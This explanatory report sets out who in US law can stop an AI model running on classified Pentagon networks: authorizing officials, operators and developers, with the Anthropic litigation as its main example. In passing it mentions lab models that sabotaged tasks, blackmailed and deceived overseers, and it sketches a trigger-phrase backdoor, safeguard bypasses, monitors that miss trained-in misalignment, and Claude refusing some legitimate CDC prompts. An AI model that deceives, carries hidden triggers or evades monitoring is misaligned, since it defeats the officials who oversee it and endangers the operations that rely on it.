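# Who has the legal power to shut off an AI model running on classified US government systems

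## What does it mean for an AI model to run on a classified system, and who is involved?

Since 2024, US military and intelligence staff have used commercial large language models, first Anthropic's Claude and more recently OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Some of that work happens on classified systems, which are computers and networks the government has approved for national security secrets. The company that trained the model (the developer) cannot reach those machines, whereas the maker of an ordinary online service can change it or switch it off at any time. It is therefore much less obvious who may stop a model on a classified system if something goes wrong. The candidates are the official who authorized the system, that official's superiors, the company that runs the cloud, and the developer. This is a question of US law; allied governments have their own rules for their own networks.

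### Classified systems

Under Executive Order 13526, officials classify information by how much harm its disclosure could do. The levels above Confidential are Secret, for information whose disclosure could cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) uses one network, SIPRNet, for information up to Secret and another, JWICS, for Top Secret.

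The Pentagon also grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work, Level 6 covers Secret, and Level 7 is a common label for anything above Secret. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pentagon's statement that AI models now run at Levels 6 and 7.

People often call these networks air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to the internet. Machines within a network can still be connected to each other. SIPRNet, for example, links a great many machines across the world. Files move between these networks and the internet on physical media or through guarded transfer devices that inspect them, and a new model has to enter the same way.

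An accredited environment is a set of machines and networks that the government has formally approved to hold classified information. A March 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the secrecy rules, forbids agency staff to enter classified information into any AI system that has internet access, connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or interacts with an environment without the right accreditation (ISOO, 2026). An analyst therefore cannot paste a Secret document into the public version of ChatGPT and must instead use a model running in an environment accredited for Secret information.

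Classified systems belong to a broader legal category called national security systems. In the federal information security statute (44 U.S.C. § 3552), Congress defined this category to include any system that holds classified information, as well as systems for intelligence, the command of military forces and weapons, even if they hold nothing classified. National security systems have their own security rules, separate from those for the rest of the government.

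Under those rules, a senior government official called the authorizing official accepts the risk of running a system and can withdraw that acceptance. The official's written decision, called the authorization to operate, often has conditions and an end date. It covers a defined list of components, called the authorization boundary. A cloud region usually has one authorization and an application running on it has another, so a single model can depend on two officials.

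### From the training cluster to the analyst

The best public account of how a model gets onto these systems is in a district court order from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In early 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) ruled the designation unlawful. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's separate challenge under another statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Much of the district court's description of the technology rests on Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not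 rebut.

One example is Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security users. Anthropic trains it on an ordinary commercial cluster, outside any classified network. Training produces the weights, a file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without any contact with the company that made it.

Anthropic then provides a copy of the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, which is its only role in deployment, according to the district court. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it is approved for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with model baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests. It holds a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting,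 which lets it support classified projects but does not give it a connection to the machines running the model.

The approved copy goes onto servers in a classified cloud region, a data center or group of data centers that serves only classified customers. Amazon and Microsoft both sell such regions. The company that sells the region is the operator, and its cleared staff keep the servers running. The model is static. It does not learn from use, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic must train a replacement that passes the same tests. This is close to what ISOO describes as a closed AI system, whose behavior stays fixed until developers or administrators modify it. ISOO also lists "deterministic behavior" as typical of closed systems, which fits language models badly because the same weights can give different answers to the same question.

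Analysts rarely use the model directly. They usually work in a government application that sends requests to the model and displays its responses. A contractor, called an integrator, builds the model into that application. For Claude, the best-known integrator was Palantir, whose Maven Smart System sorts and analyzes intelligence data.

The firms whose platforms carried Claude to the Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, a contractual list of forbidden uses. The Pentagon's version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wants an "any lawful use" clause instead, which would let the government use a model for any purpose the law allows.

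The end user is an analyst, whose questions Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot access the scores, and the scoring tool cannot block anything.

The table sets out who typically holds what at each step. Individual contracts vary.

| Step | Weights | Machines | Contract | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer, or a commercial cloud it rents | No government contract needed | None needed |
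| Delivery and testing | Developer keeps the original; the Pentagon or a prime contractor receives a copy | Operator or Pentagon | Developer's license to the Pentagon or the contractor | Approval for operational use follows the tests |
| Classified cloud region | Copy on the operator's servers | Operator | Operator's hosting contract | Authorizing official for the cloud |
| Integrator's application | Same copy; the application only sends requests | Operator | Integrator's contract with the Pentagon; usage policy between developer and integrator | Authorizing official for the application |
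| Analyst | None | Government workstation | None of the analyst's own | A user account under the application's authorization |

After delivery, the developer's only remaining hold is a contract, and often that contract is with the integrator and not with the government.

### Which models are on classified networks

Claude was the first AI model used on classified systems. Intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the district court. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security missions. Being chosen did not mean that a company's model was deployed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that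 the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

That changed after the break with Anthropic on February 27, 2026. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the move off Anthropic was complete and that Maven users already had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

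The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to BBC reporting carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then confirmed the withdrawal on CBS and said it had not hampered operations. Palantir sells the platform in question, so his claim about operations deserves some caution.

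As of October 2026, ChatGPT and Grok run on the Pentagon's classified systems and Claude, by these accounts, does not. However, the district court noted press reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Google's position is less clear. Public evidence shows tests in June and wider cooperation since, but no confirmed classified use.

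GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, is separate from the deployments described above. It has more than 1.3 million users. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to it at the end of August, but only for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

### Four ways to shut off a model

"Shut-off" can mean any of four acts, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. Suppose an analyst uses a model to summarize intercepted messages, and an automatic job sends it each night's new messages to sort. The summaries start to include information that isn't in any of the messages, and somebody decides to shut the model off.

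The mildest step is to block the model's users. An administrator disables the analysts' accounts, so they can no longer send it questions. But the nightly job has its own credentials, so it keeps sending messages to the model and filing the answers.

An engineer at the operator can stop the running model. Its current job then fails, and it produces no new text. But the weights stay on the disk, so anyone with the right privileges can start the model again, perhaps within minutes.

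Once the engineer deletes the weights and their backups, nobody can restart the model in that cloud region without a new copy. But the supply contract is still in force, so the integrator can ask for one, and the same model could be running again a week later.

The remaining act is to end supply and support, after which no new copies, replacements or technical help arrive.

These four acts are not listed in order of severity. If the developer takes the last one, ending supply, and nobody does anything else, the nightly job runs as before, because the file on the disk works without anything further from the developer. This is a problem for the developer, since ending supply is the only one of the four acts it can carry out from its own offices.

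Agencies have mixed these acts in practice. When President Trump told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, which leave the model itself untouched. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor, which ends supply. The district court describes all three agencies' actions as steps to comply with one directive. In a separate order on March 5, two days after the formal finding that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

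### Right, ability and duty

Whichever act is in question, a decision right is different from technical ability and from a duty to act. A decision right is the legal authority to decide whether the model runs. Technical ability is the practical means to stop it. A duty to act is an obligation to stop it, or at least to respond, when some event occurs.

The same person seldom has the technical ability to stop a model, the authority to order it stopped, and a duty to act. The operator's engineer can stop the model with a few commands but has no authority to decide that the military should do without it. The authorizing official has that authority but may never have logged in to the server. An official who has both the authority and a staff able to carry out the order may still have no duty to act on a warning.

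The hardest case is a misaligned model, which pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer and users did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues note that models in laboratory tests have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail and deceived their overseers, but add that such behavior in adversarial tests does not show that a deployed model will do the same. A developer could well discover such a fault after delivery, while studying its own copy of the weights. The deployed copy is static, so it has the same weights and very probably the same fault, though a different application around it may change how the fault appears. The developer would then know more about the danger than anyone inside the classified network, but other people would have the authority and the means to stop the model.

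## Can the developer switch the model off from outside?

Anthropic cannot switch off Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems from outside. The public record on this point is detailed because the Pentagon originally claimed the opposite in its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI has described a closer relationship with its deployed models, and its staff may be able to block their use from inside the network. But there is no public evidence that any developer can stop a model on a classified network from its own offices.

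### The Pentagon's claim

In a four-page memo of March 2, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines, the uses it refuses to allow. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways for an outsider to gain access or control). The memo was the only risk analysis behind the supply chain designation, and Michael finished it after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the designation on social media. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the memo's main passages in its August order.

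Michael said in a March 17 court declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the Pentagon's Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The government's lawyers made a similar argument in a 40-page filing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

A commander has good reason to fear a supplier that can switch a model off from outside. But a developer would need the same power to stop a misaligned model, so Anthropic could step in during an emergency only if Michael was right that it has this power.

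Part of the memo was about the contract rather than technical control. Michael wrote that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If an officer had skipped the call, the Pentagon would have broken its agreement, but Anthropic could not have stopped Claude from answering. The district court found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

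### What Anthropic can reach

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded to the technical claims in a sworn declaration. The company's chief science officer also submitted one. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The deployed model is static, so it cannot drift as Michael feared, and Anthropic can change it only by supplying a tested replacement.

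Even with an off switch, Anthropic would have trouble knowing when to use it, because the evidence that a model was misbehaving would be in conversations Anthropic cannot read.

Claude Gov's monitor does not fill that gap. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read, so Claude handles a prompt with a very high score like any other. The public version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor also scores prompts, which makes it better suited to catching misuse by people than misbehavior by the model, since a misaligned model could give a harmful answer to an innocent question.

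Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it had no control, and the court decided the case on written evidence, so Ramasamy did not have to defend the declaration at a trial. But the government and its contractors had the machines, the test results and a strong incentive to prove Ramasamy wrong, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. They also relied on Ramasamy's account of the testing in their argument.

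The government soon backed away from the claim. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the warning about a shut-off during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". The district court treated this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded. It also recorded a broader concession that Claude's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

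In Anthropic's other case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which later ruled against the company in September, ordered both sides to address whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic replied in a 96-page filing that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested leaving the real-time kill switch aside and said the Pentagon still had a concern: "The model is unpredictable."

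### What a developer can build in beforehand

The government's remaining argument was about what Anthropic might do to a model before handing it over. At the district court's July 30 hearing, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed its specifications, but cannot do that with a frontier model (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the hearing). He argued that each new version therefore gives the developer another chance to add a guardrail without the Pentagon's knowledge. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that the government had turned to this theory only after Anthropic showed that it had no control after deployment.

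Harlow gave the example of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some staff prompts in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The district court found no sign of malice or negligence. Still, the episode shows that restrictions a developer sets in advance can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

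A developer could train a model to refuse certain requests, and it would still refuse them after being installed on the classified network. But the developer could not decide later to trigger those refusals, because people and programs inside the network supply the text the model responds to. In theory, the developer could train the model to stop working when it meets a secret phrase, then plant the phrase in a document likely to reach an analyst. That would be sabotage, which is roughly what the government said it feared.

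It is less clear whether the Pentagon's tests would catch hidden behavior that appears only after a rare phrase. Prompts that resemble real tasks are a sensible way to check whether the model does the job, but they are poorly suited to finding this kind of behavior. The court did not have to settle the question, because the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate.

The court accepted as undisputed that language models can respond in ways that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. If Anthropic found such a fault in its own copy of Claude Gov after delivery, the deployed model would keep running while others tested a replacement, and the Pentagon would decide whether and when to install it.

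### OpenAI's cleared staff and safeguards

OpenAI claims that its deal with the Department of War has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It published its account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on February 28, the day after it reached the deal. The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and checks around the model, and says that it runs the stack itself. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

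OpenAI did not name the cloud. At the time of the deal, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. A "cloud-only" deployment can run on another company's cloud. If the models are in that company's classified region, its staff control the servers, and OpenAI can't stop the running model or delete the weights unless someone gives it the necessary privileges.

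OpenAI's safety stack includes classifiers, programs (often smaller AI models) that check prompts or answers for forbidden content. OpenAI says it can run and update them to verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Claude Gov's monitor gives Anthropic no comparable ability. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether the classifiers can block requests or only flag them. If they can block requests, whoever updates them could make them reject everything, which would shut out the analysts and any automatic jobs that pass through the same filter. The model would still be running, and an administrator who could route requests around the filter could make it usable again.

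OpenAI probably could not run the filters over a live connection from San Francisco, because classified information may not be entered into AI systems connected to outside infrastructure. More likely, cleared OpenAI employees run them from inside the network, or the operator runs software that OpenAI supplies. An employee inside the network might well be technically able to block the model's use, but would need a clearance and a user account that the government can take away. Being able to block the model also would not give the employee the right to decide that the military should do without it.

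"In the loop" is even vaguer. It could mean that a researcher approves sensitive uses, or only that the researcher sees occasional reports. Even occasional reports could be valuable if the model were misaligned, because a cleared researcher might see behavior that nobody at Anthropic could see in Claude Gov.

There are other reasons to doubt that OpenAI has a real off-switch. In its account of the deal, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. It doesn't mention turning the model off, though a company that could do so would have had good reason to say so there. According to the district court, Hegseth had told Anthropic three days before the deal that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly told his employees that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater",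 but his view carries less weight because he was describing a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business.

OpenAI also wrote its account before its models had replaced Claude, so the account describes a plan. If the plan went ahead as written, OpenAI probably can't interfere with the model's use from outside, but probably has some ability to do so through people on the inside.

### When the developer runs the servers

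Anthropic's public service works differently, because customers send requests to servers that Anthropic controls. In June 2026 the company used that control to withdraw Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public version had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

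On the evening of June 11, Amazon showed officials a way around those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos.

The formal order, an export control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from the two models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Failure to comply carried financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans the directive did not cover, because it could not sort its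 users by nationality.

Anthropic took four hours and 38 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, a product that the company said had hundreds of millions of users. The technical step may have taken much less time. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model was still replying at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 the script got an error message recommending another Claude model.

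This shut-off blocked users, which is the mildest of the four kinds. Perez recounts that Anthropic kept the weights and restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a classifier to catch the bypass. Because the model ran on Anthropic's own servers, the company could put a new filter in front of the same model and switch it back on. It can do neither with a copy of Claude Gov in a classified cloud region.

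The government could not switch Fable 5 off itself, so it first asked Anthropic to do it and then issued a legal order. If a model were running on a classified network, Anthropic would have to ask the government to switch it off, and has no power to order the government to do so.

Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the directive, according to a June Nextgov/FCW story summarized by GovCon Wire. Ramasamy's evidence suggests that Anthropic cannot shut off copies it has handed over for use on the Pentagon's systems. But the agency's staff may have been using Mythos 5 through Anthropic's own servers, where Anthropic could cut them off like any other customer. Alternatively, officials may have stopped a local copy themselves. It is unclear from the public reports which happened.

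## Can the authorizing official order the model off?

An authorizing official can order the model off, but only within the system that the official authorized. At the Pentagon, the official can revoke a system's authorization at any time, and nobody may lawfully run the system after that. This is the most direct legal way to stop a model on a classified network. Its main weakness is that the official authorizes a whole system rather than the model within it, so the same model can keep running in other systems under other officials. The process also developed to deal with hackers and leaks, so it is poorly suited to a model whose only fault is its own behavior.

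### How a system gets its authorization

The main document is the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), or Instruction 8510.01. It covers classified and unclassified systems across the military services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. The department adapted the framework's steps from *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies.

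Systems that hold Sensitive Compartmented Information, intelligence whose sources and methods need extra protection, are also subject to the intelligence agencies' own rules, chiefly Intelligence Community Directive 503. That directive also relies on an authorizing official, so the basic power is similar, although different people hold it.

The Pentagon has kept trying to speed up the process, and in 2025 it announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It is unclear how far this changes an official's powers, but authorizations still exist. *Outpaced*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Carroll, 2026), describes them as a major barrier between commercial software and the military.

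An official who signs an authorization to operate agrees "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, other organizations and the nation, but does not certify that the system is safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program* attributes this definition to the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified systems across the government.

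Under the Department of Defense instruction, the head of each military service or agency appoints an authorizing official for every system. Only government personnel can hold the role, so the official can't come from the developer or the operator. The Pentagon prefers senior leaders from the organizations that use the systems, rather than only from IT offices, because it wants them to balance security against the mission. In an emergency, such an official might be more willing to order the model off because they understand how a bad summary could harm an operation, or more reluctant because they have the most to lose without the tool.

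Take the application from earlier, in which a model summarizes intercepted messages for analysts. Before it can run, it has to go through roughly these steps:

1. The system owner, who is responsible for the application, describes it and the information it will hold. The owner then rates how much harm would follow if someone leaked the information, altered it or made it unavailable.
2. The owner chooses security controls from the Committee on National Security Systems' catalogue. A control is a safeguard, such as limiting who can log in, keeping audit records or scanning for known vulnerabilities.
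3. Engineers put the controls in place, and an assessor checks whether they work.
4. The owner sends the official a package containing the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of unfixed weaknesses with a plan for fixing each one.
5. The official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The official can delegate much of the work but has to make the decision personally. If the risk is "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of that service or agency can give directions and must record whether they agree before the official issues an authorization.

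The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, allow it to run only for testing, or refuse. Conditions are common enough to appear in the standard procedure of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which authorizes classified systems at companies it regulates. The commission's approval letter states how long the authorization lasts, what the company must keep doing, and what it must fix.

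For the message application, an official could require a person to check every summary against the original before anyone relies on it, and could also require the unit to turn off the nightly automatic job. These conditions would help with a suspected fault because the official could impose them without first proving that the model is dangerous enough to stop.

### When the official can reopen the decision

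An authorization is supposed to be under constant review. Staff monitor the system and test its controls at least once a year, and a significant modification triggers a new assessment. If the authorization has an end date, officials also review it when it expires.

None of these triggers fits well when a developer discovers something about a model already in use. Suppose Anthropic found that Claude Gov slants its summaries toward what the reader seems to want. Nothing in the classified system would have changed since the official authorized it, so there would be no modification to assess.

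Under the Department of Defense instruction, an authorizing official may downgrade or revoke an authorization "at any time if risk conditions or concerns so warrant". This is a low standard, because the official doesn't need proof of a breach. The instruction also doesn't give the developer or the integrator a hearing first. Downgrading could mean replacing a full authorization with a conditional one. The word "may" leaves the choice to the official, and whether any policy obliges an official to act on a warning is a separate question.

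Once the official revokes the authorization, Pentagon organizations may no longer operate the system, because they may operate only systems with a current authorization. The program manager, who runs the project that built or bought the system, has to enforce the decision, and the technical staff, not the official, carry it out. If they ignored it, they would be accountable under the instruction for running an unauthorized system.

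### Taking out the model or stopping the whole system

The official's decision applies to everything inside the authorization boundary. For the message application, that might include a search tool, a map, a database of old reports and the connection to the model. Revoking the authorization stops all of it, even if only the model caused the problem.

In the Pentagon, an AI model normally doesn't have its own authorization. The instruction exempts technology "below the system level" from needing one, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies this exemption directly to AI models. The infrastructure layer, the servers and software that host the model, needs an authorization to operate. The model needs only an assessment, whose results go into the infrastructure's authorization package. Those results include where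 the model came from, how it was trained, what the security scans found and how it performed in tests.

Adding a model to an approved system will therefore not usually require a new authorization. But the authorizing official makes the final decision, and the guide calls for a new decision if the model changes the system's risk. The guide is not binding, so parts of the Pentagon can do this differently.

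The arrangement makes it easy to install a model, but it also means there is no "authorization for Claude" to revoke. An official who wants to stop only the model has to do so indirectly. System owners must run their systems as the official directs, so the official could make removing the model a condition of keeping the rest of the authorization. Staff would then disconnect the model and leave the map and the database running.

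How well this works depends on how the integrator built the application. If the model only answers questions in a chat window, analysts can keep working without it. If it sorts every incoming message before any other step, removing it may leave a system that still runs but does nothing useful. In practice, the official would then have to stop the whole system or keep the model until a replacement was ready.

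On some systems, staff can return to an earlier model instead of shutting the system's AI off entirely. The guide describes packaging models in containers, which are self-contained software bundles, to make this possible. Rolling back quickly fixes a fault that first appeared in the latest version. It is less useful for misalignment, because the developer may have trained both versions in much the same way, so someone would have to check that the older model doesn't have the same problem.

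Stopping the system also doesn't delete the model. The guide covers deletion under decommissioning, which means permanently retiring a system. Staff must then account for the model's weights, data, test results and containers, and any web applications built around it. In a cloud, they destroy the encryption keys, which leaves the stored files in place but unreadable. For storage devices, they follow a National Security Agency manual on wiping and destruction.

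These rules exist to keep sensitive material from leaking after a system retires. The guide doesn't automatically require deletion when an official revokes an authorization, so a stopped model could stay on the disk until the official restored it. That makes sense for an ordinary security flaw, which engineers can patch before switching the system back on. Since nobody can patch a static model, an official convinced that one was misaligned should probably order its deletion as well.

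### One model under four authorizations

The same model can serve many units, and the Pentagon encourages them to reuse each other's security tests and paperwork, a practice it calls reciprocity. One official's approval usually doesn't cover every unit, though Carroll says that program managers and contractors commonly believe it does. An authorization covers particular people using particular technology for a particular mission, so a different unit that uses the same software for something else needs a separate authorization.

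An authorization to use is a lighter arrangement. Under NIST's definition, which the software company Rise8 reproduces, a "customer organization" accepts the existing authorization package for a system that another organization has authorized. The customer's official still makes a decision, but it is about whether to rely on the other organization's system.

A made-up example shows why the difference matters. A model sits on servers in a classified cloud region, and four authorizations depend on it or support it:

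- The cloud region has its own authorization to operate.
- The Army has an authorization for its message application, which sends requests to the model.
- The Air Force has an authorization to use the Army's application, so its analysts log in to the same system.
- The Navy has built a separate application for maintenance reports, which sends requests to the same copy of the model. The Navy's official reused the Army's test results but issued a separate authorization.

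The Army's official then learns that the model has been inventing details in its summaries, and revokes the authorization for the Army's application. Army analysts lose the tool, and so do Air Force analysts, who were relying on that authorized system. But the Navy's application keeps working, because the model is still running in the cloud and the Navy's official has not changed anything.

| Authorization revoked | Army application | Air Force access to it | Navy application | Model in the cloud |
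|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army's | Stops | Stops | Continues | Keeps running |
| Air Force's authorization to use | Continues | Stops | Continues | Keeps running |
| Navy's | Continues | Continues | Stops | Keeps running |
| Cloud region's | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops, with everything else in the region |

Revoking one system's authorization also affects the systems that depend on it, but not others that only use the same model. Only the cloud's authorizing official can stop the model for everyone with one decision. However, revoking the whole region's authorization would also shut down databases and applications unrelated to AI, so it is close to unusable as a response to one bad model. The official would more likely tell the operator to remove the model and leave the region running.

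The Navy's official could reach the same conclusion as the Army's, but would have to hear about the problem first. The Department of Defense instruction requires officials to make sure their decisions are on record and available to "all parties" throughout a system's life. It isn't clear that the Navy would count as a party to the Army's application. Even if it did, a database entry would be less likely to alert its official than a phone call. The Navy might also reasonably disagree, since an invented detail in a maintenance report may be easier to catch than one in a summary of intercepted messages.

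Carroll wants reciprocity to go much further. Under the brief's proposal, an authorization from any official in the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would let every service field the system immediately, with exceptions such as nuclear command. That would probably get good software to soldiers sooner, but it would also let a misaligned model spread on one official's judgment. Revocations would therefore need to spread just as automatically, and Carroll's proposal covers approvals in much more depth than withdrawals. Carroll does suggest that officials could set rules to automatically remove systems whose owners fail to fix known vulnerabilities.

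### Who can overrule the official

The official's decision isn't always final. The Pentagon divides its work into mission areas, such as warfighting, intelligence and business, and each has a principal authorizing official who settles disputes over authorizations. The Information Security Risk Management Committee is above them, and ordinary authorizing officials must follow its directions.

This committee can overrule an official who wants to keep a system out. Under the Department of Defense instruction, if the committee accepts a system's risk on behalf of the whole department, "the receiving organization may not refuse to deploy the system". It is unclear whether an official could deploy the system and then revoke its authorization the next day. The revocation clause has no exception for these systems, but doing so would defeat the purpose of the committee's decision. The official would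 do better to take new evidence about the model back to the committee.

More senior officials can also order a model's removal, even when the authorizing official is satisfied with it. In a few cases the authorizing official is already very senior. For example, the commander of US Strategic Command holds the role for the systems that control nuclear weapons, but can delegate system-level responsibilities.

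### What happened when officials refused

Under a standing Army policy, a denial of authorization can take down systems already in use. In the Department of the Army's *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025), chief information officer Leonel Garciga told the owners of financial systems to expect inspections with one or two weeks' notice. If a system fails, Garciga's office issues a denial of authorization. The memo says that failing systems "are being taken off-line until remedied", but does not name any.

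The chief information officer issues the denial, not the authorizing official. To get it lifted, the authorizing official must work with the official responsible for the network and send the chief information officer a detailed plan for meeting the requirements. As the memo is worded, a convincing plan is enough to get the system back, even before all the repairs are complete.

The policy is good evidence that the Army is willing to switch off working systems over security failings, but weaker evidence that it would switch off a misaligned AI. Inspectors check 45 controls covering areas such as user accounts, audit records, backups and vulnerability scans. The Army can define failure in advance, and two inspectors would probably agree on whether a system had failed. Nobody has a comparable checklist for whether a language model has the wrong aims. An Army finance office can also usually manage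 for a few days without its software, but a unit in combat may not be able to.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal of a Claude model is a closer example, but it had little to do with the model's behavior. On February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, the commission denied a request to authorize the model. It explained that "use of the model is strictly prohibited", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court did not specify whether the request involved a classified system. The request was to authorize the model itself, though under the Pentagon's guide a model wouldn't normally need its own authorization.

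The government later argued that the commission and other agencies had been "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping" when they dropped Claude. The court found instead that the commission had acted on the president's directive. The court had already held that directive to be retaliation against Anthropic for its public statements, so the refusal was unlawful too.

The case shows that an agency can refuse a model quickly, and that a court may examine its reason for doing so. This shouldn't worry an official who stops a model because of a documented fault, since the court left agencies free to end their use of Anthropic's products by lawful means. If Anthropic itself had reported the fault and asked for the removal, it would have no obvious reason to sue.

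### Whether misalignment counts as a security risk

An authorizing official could doubt that misalignment falls within the job. The glossary of the Department of Defense instruction defines cybersecurity risk as the chance of certain harms "as a result of a cyber-attack or breach". A misaligned model may do harm without an attack or breach, while running exactly the weights that the developer delivered.

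But the better reading is that the official can still act. The decision to authorize a system depends on whether the risk to operations, people and the nation is acceptable, and that test isn't limited to attacks. The revocation clause isn't either, since it refers broadly to "concerns". A model that keeps inserting false claims into intelligence summaries clearly puts operations at risk, whether or not an attack is the cause.

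The harder problem is that the process may never alert the official to the fault. The Department of Defense guide lists bias, drift, poisoned data, faulty software libraries and configuration errors among the threats to a deployed model, but not a model that learned the wrong aims in training. It recommends monitoring for departures from "expected, trained behavior", which would help if an attacker changed how the model behaved. A model misaligned from the start could pass this check, because its bad behavior came from its training.

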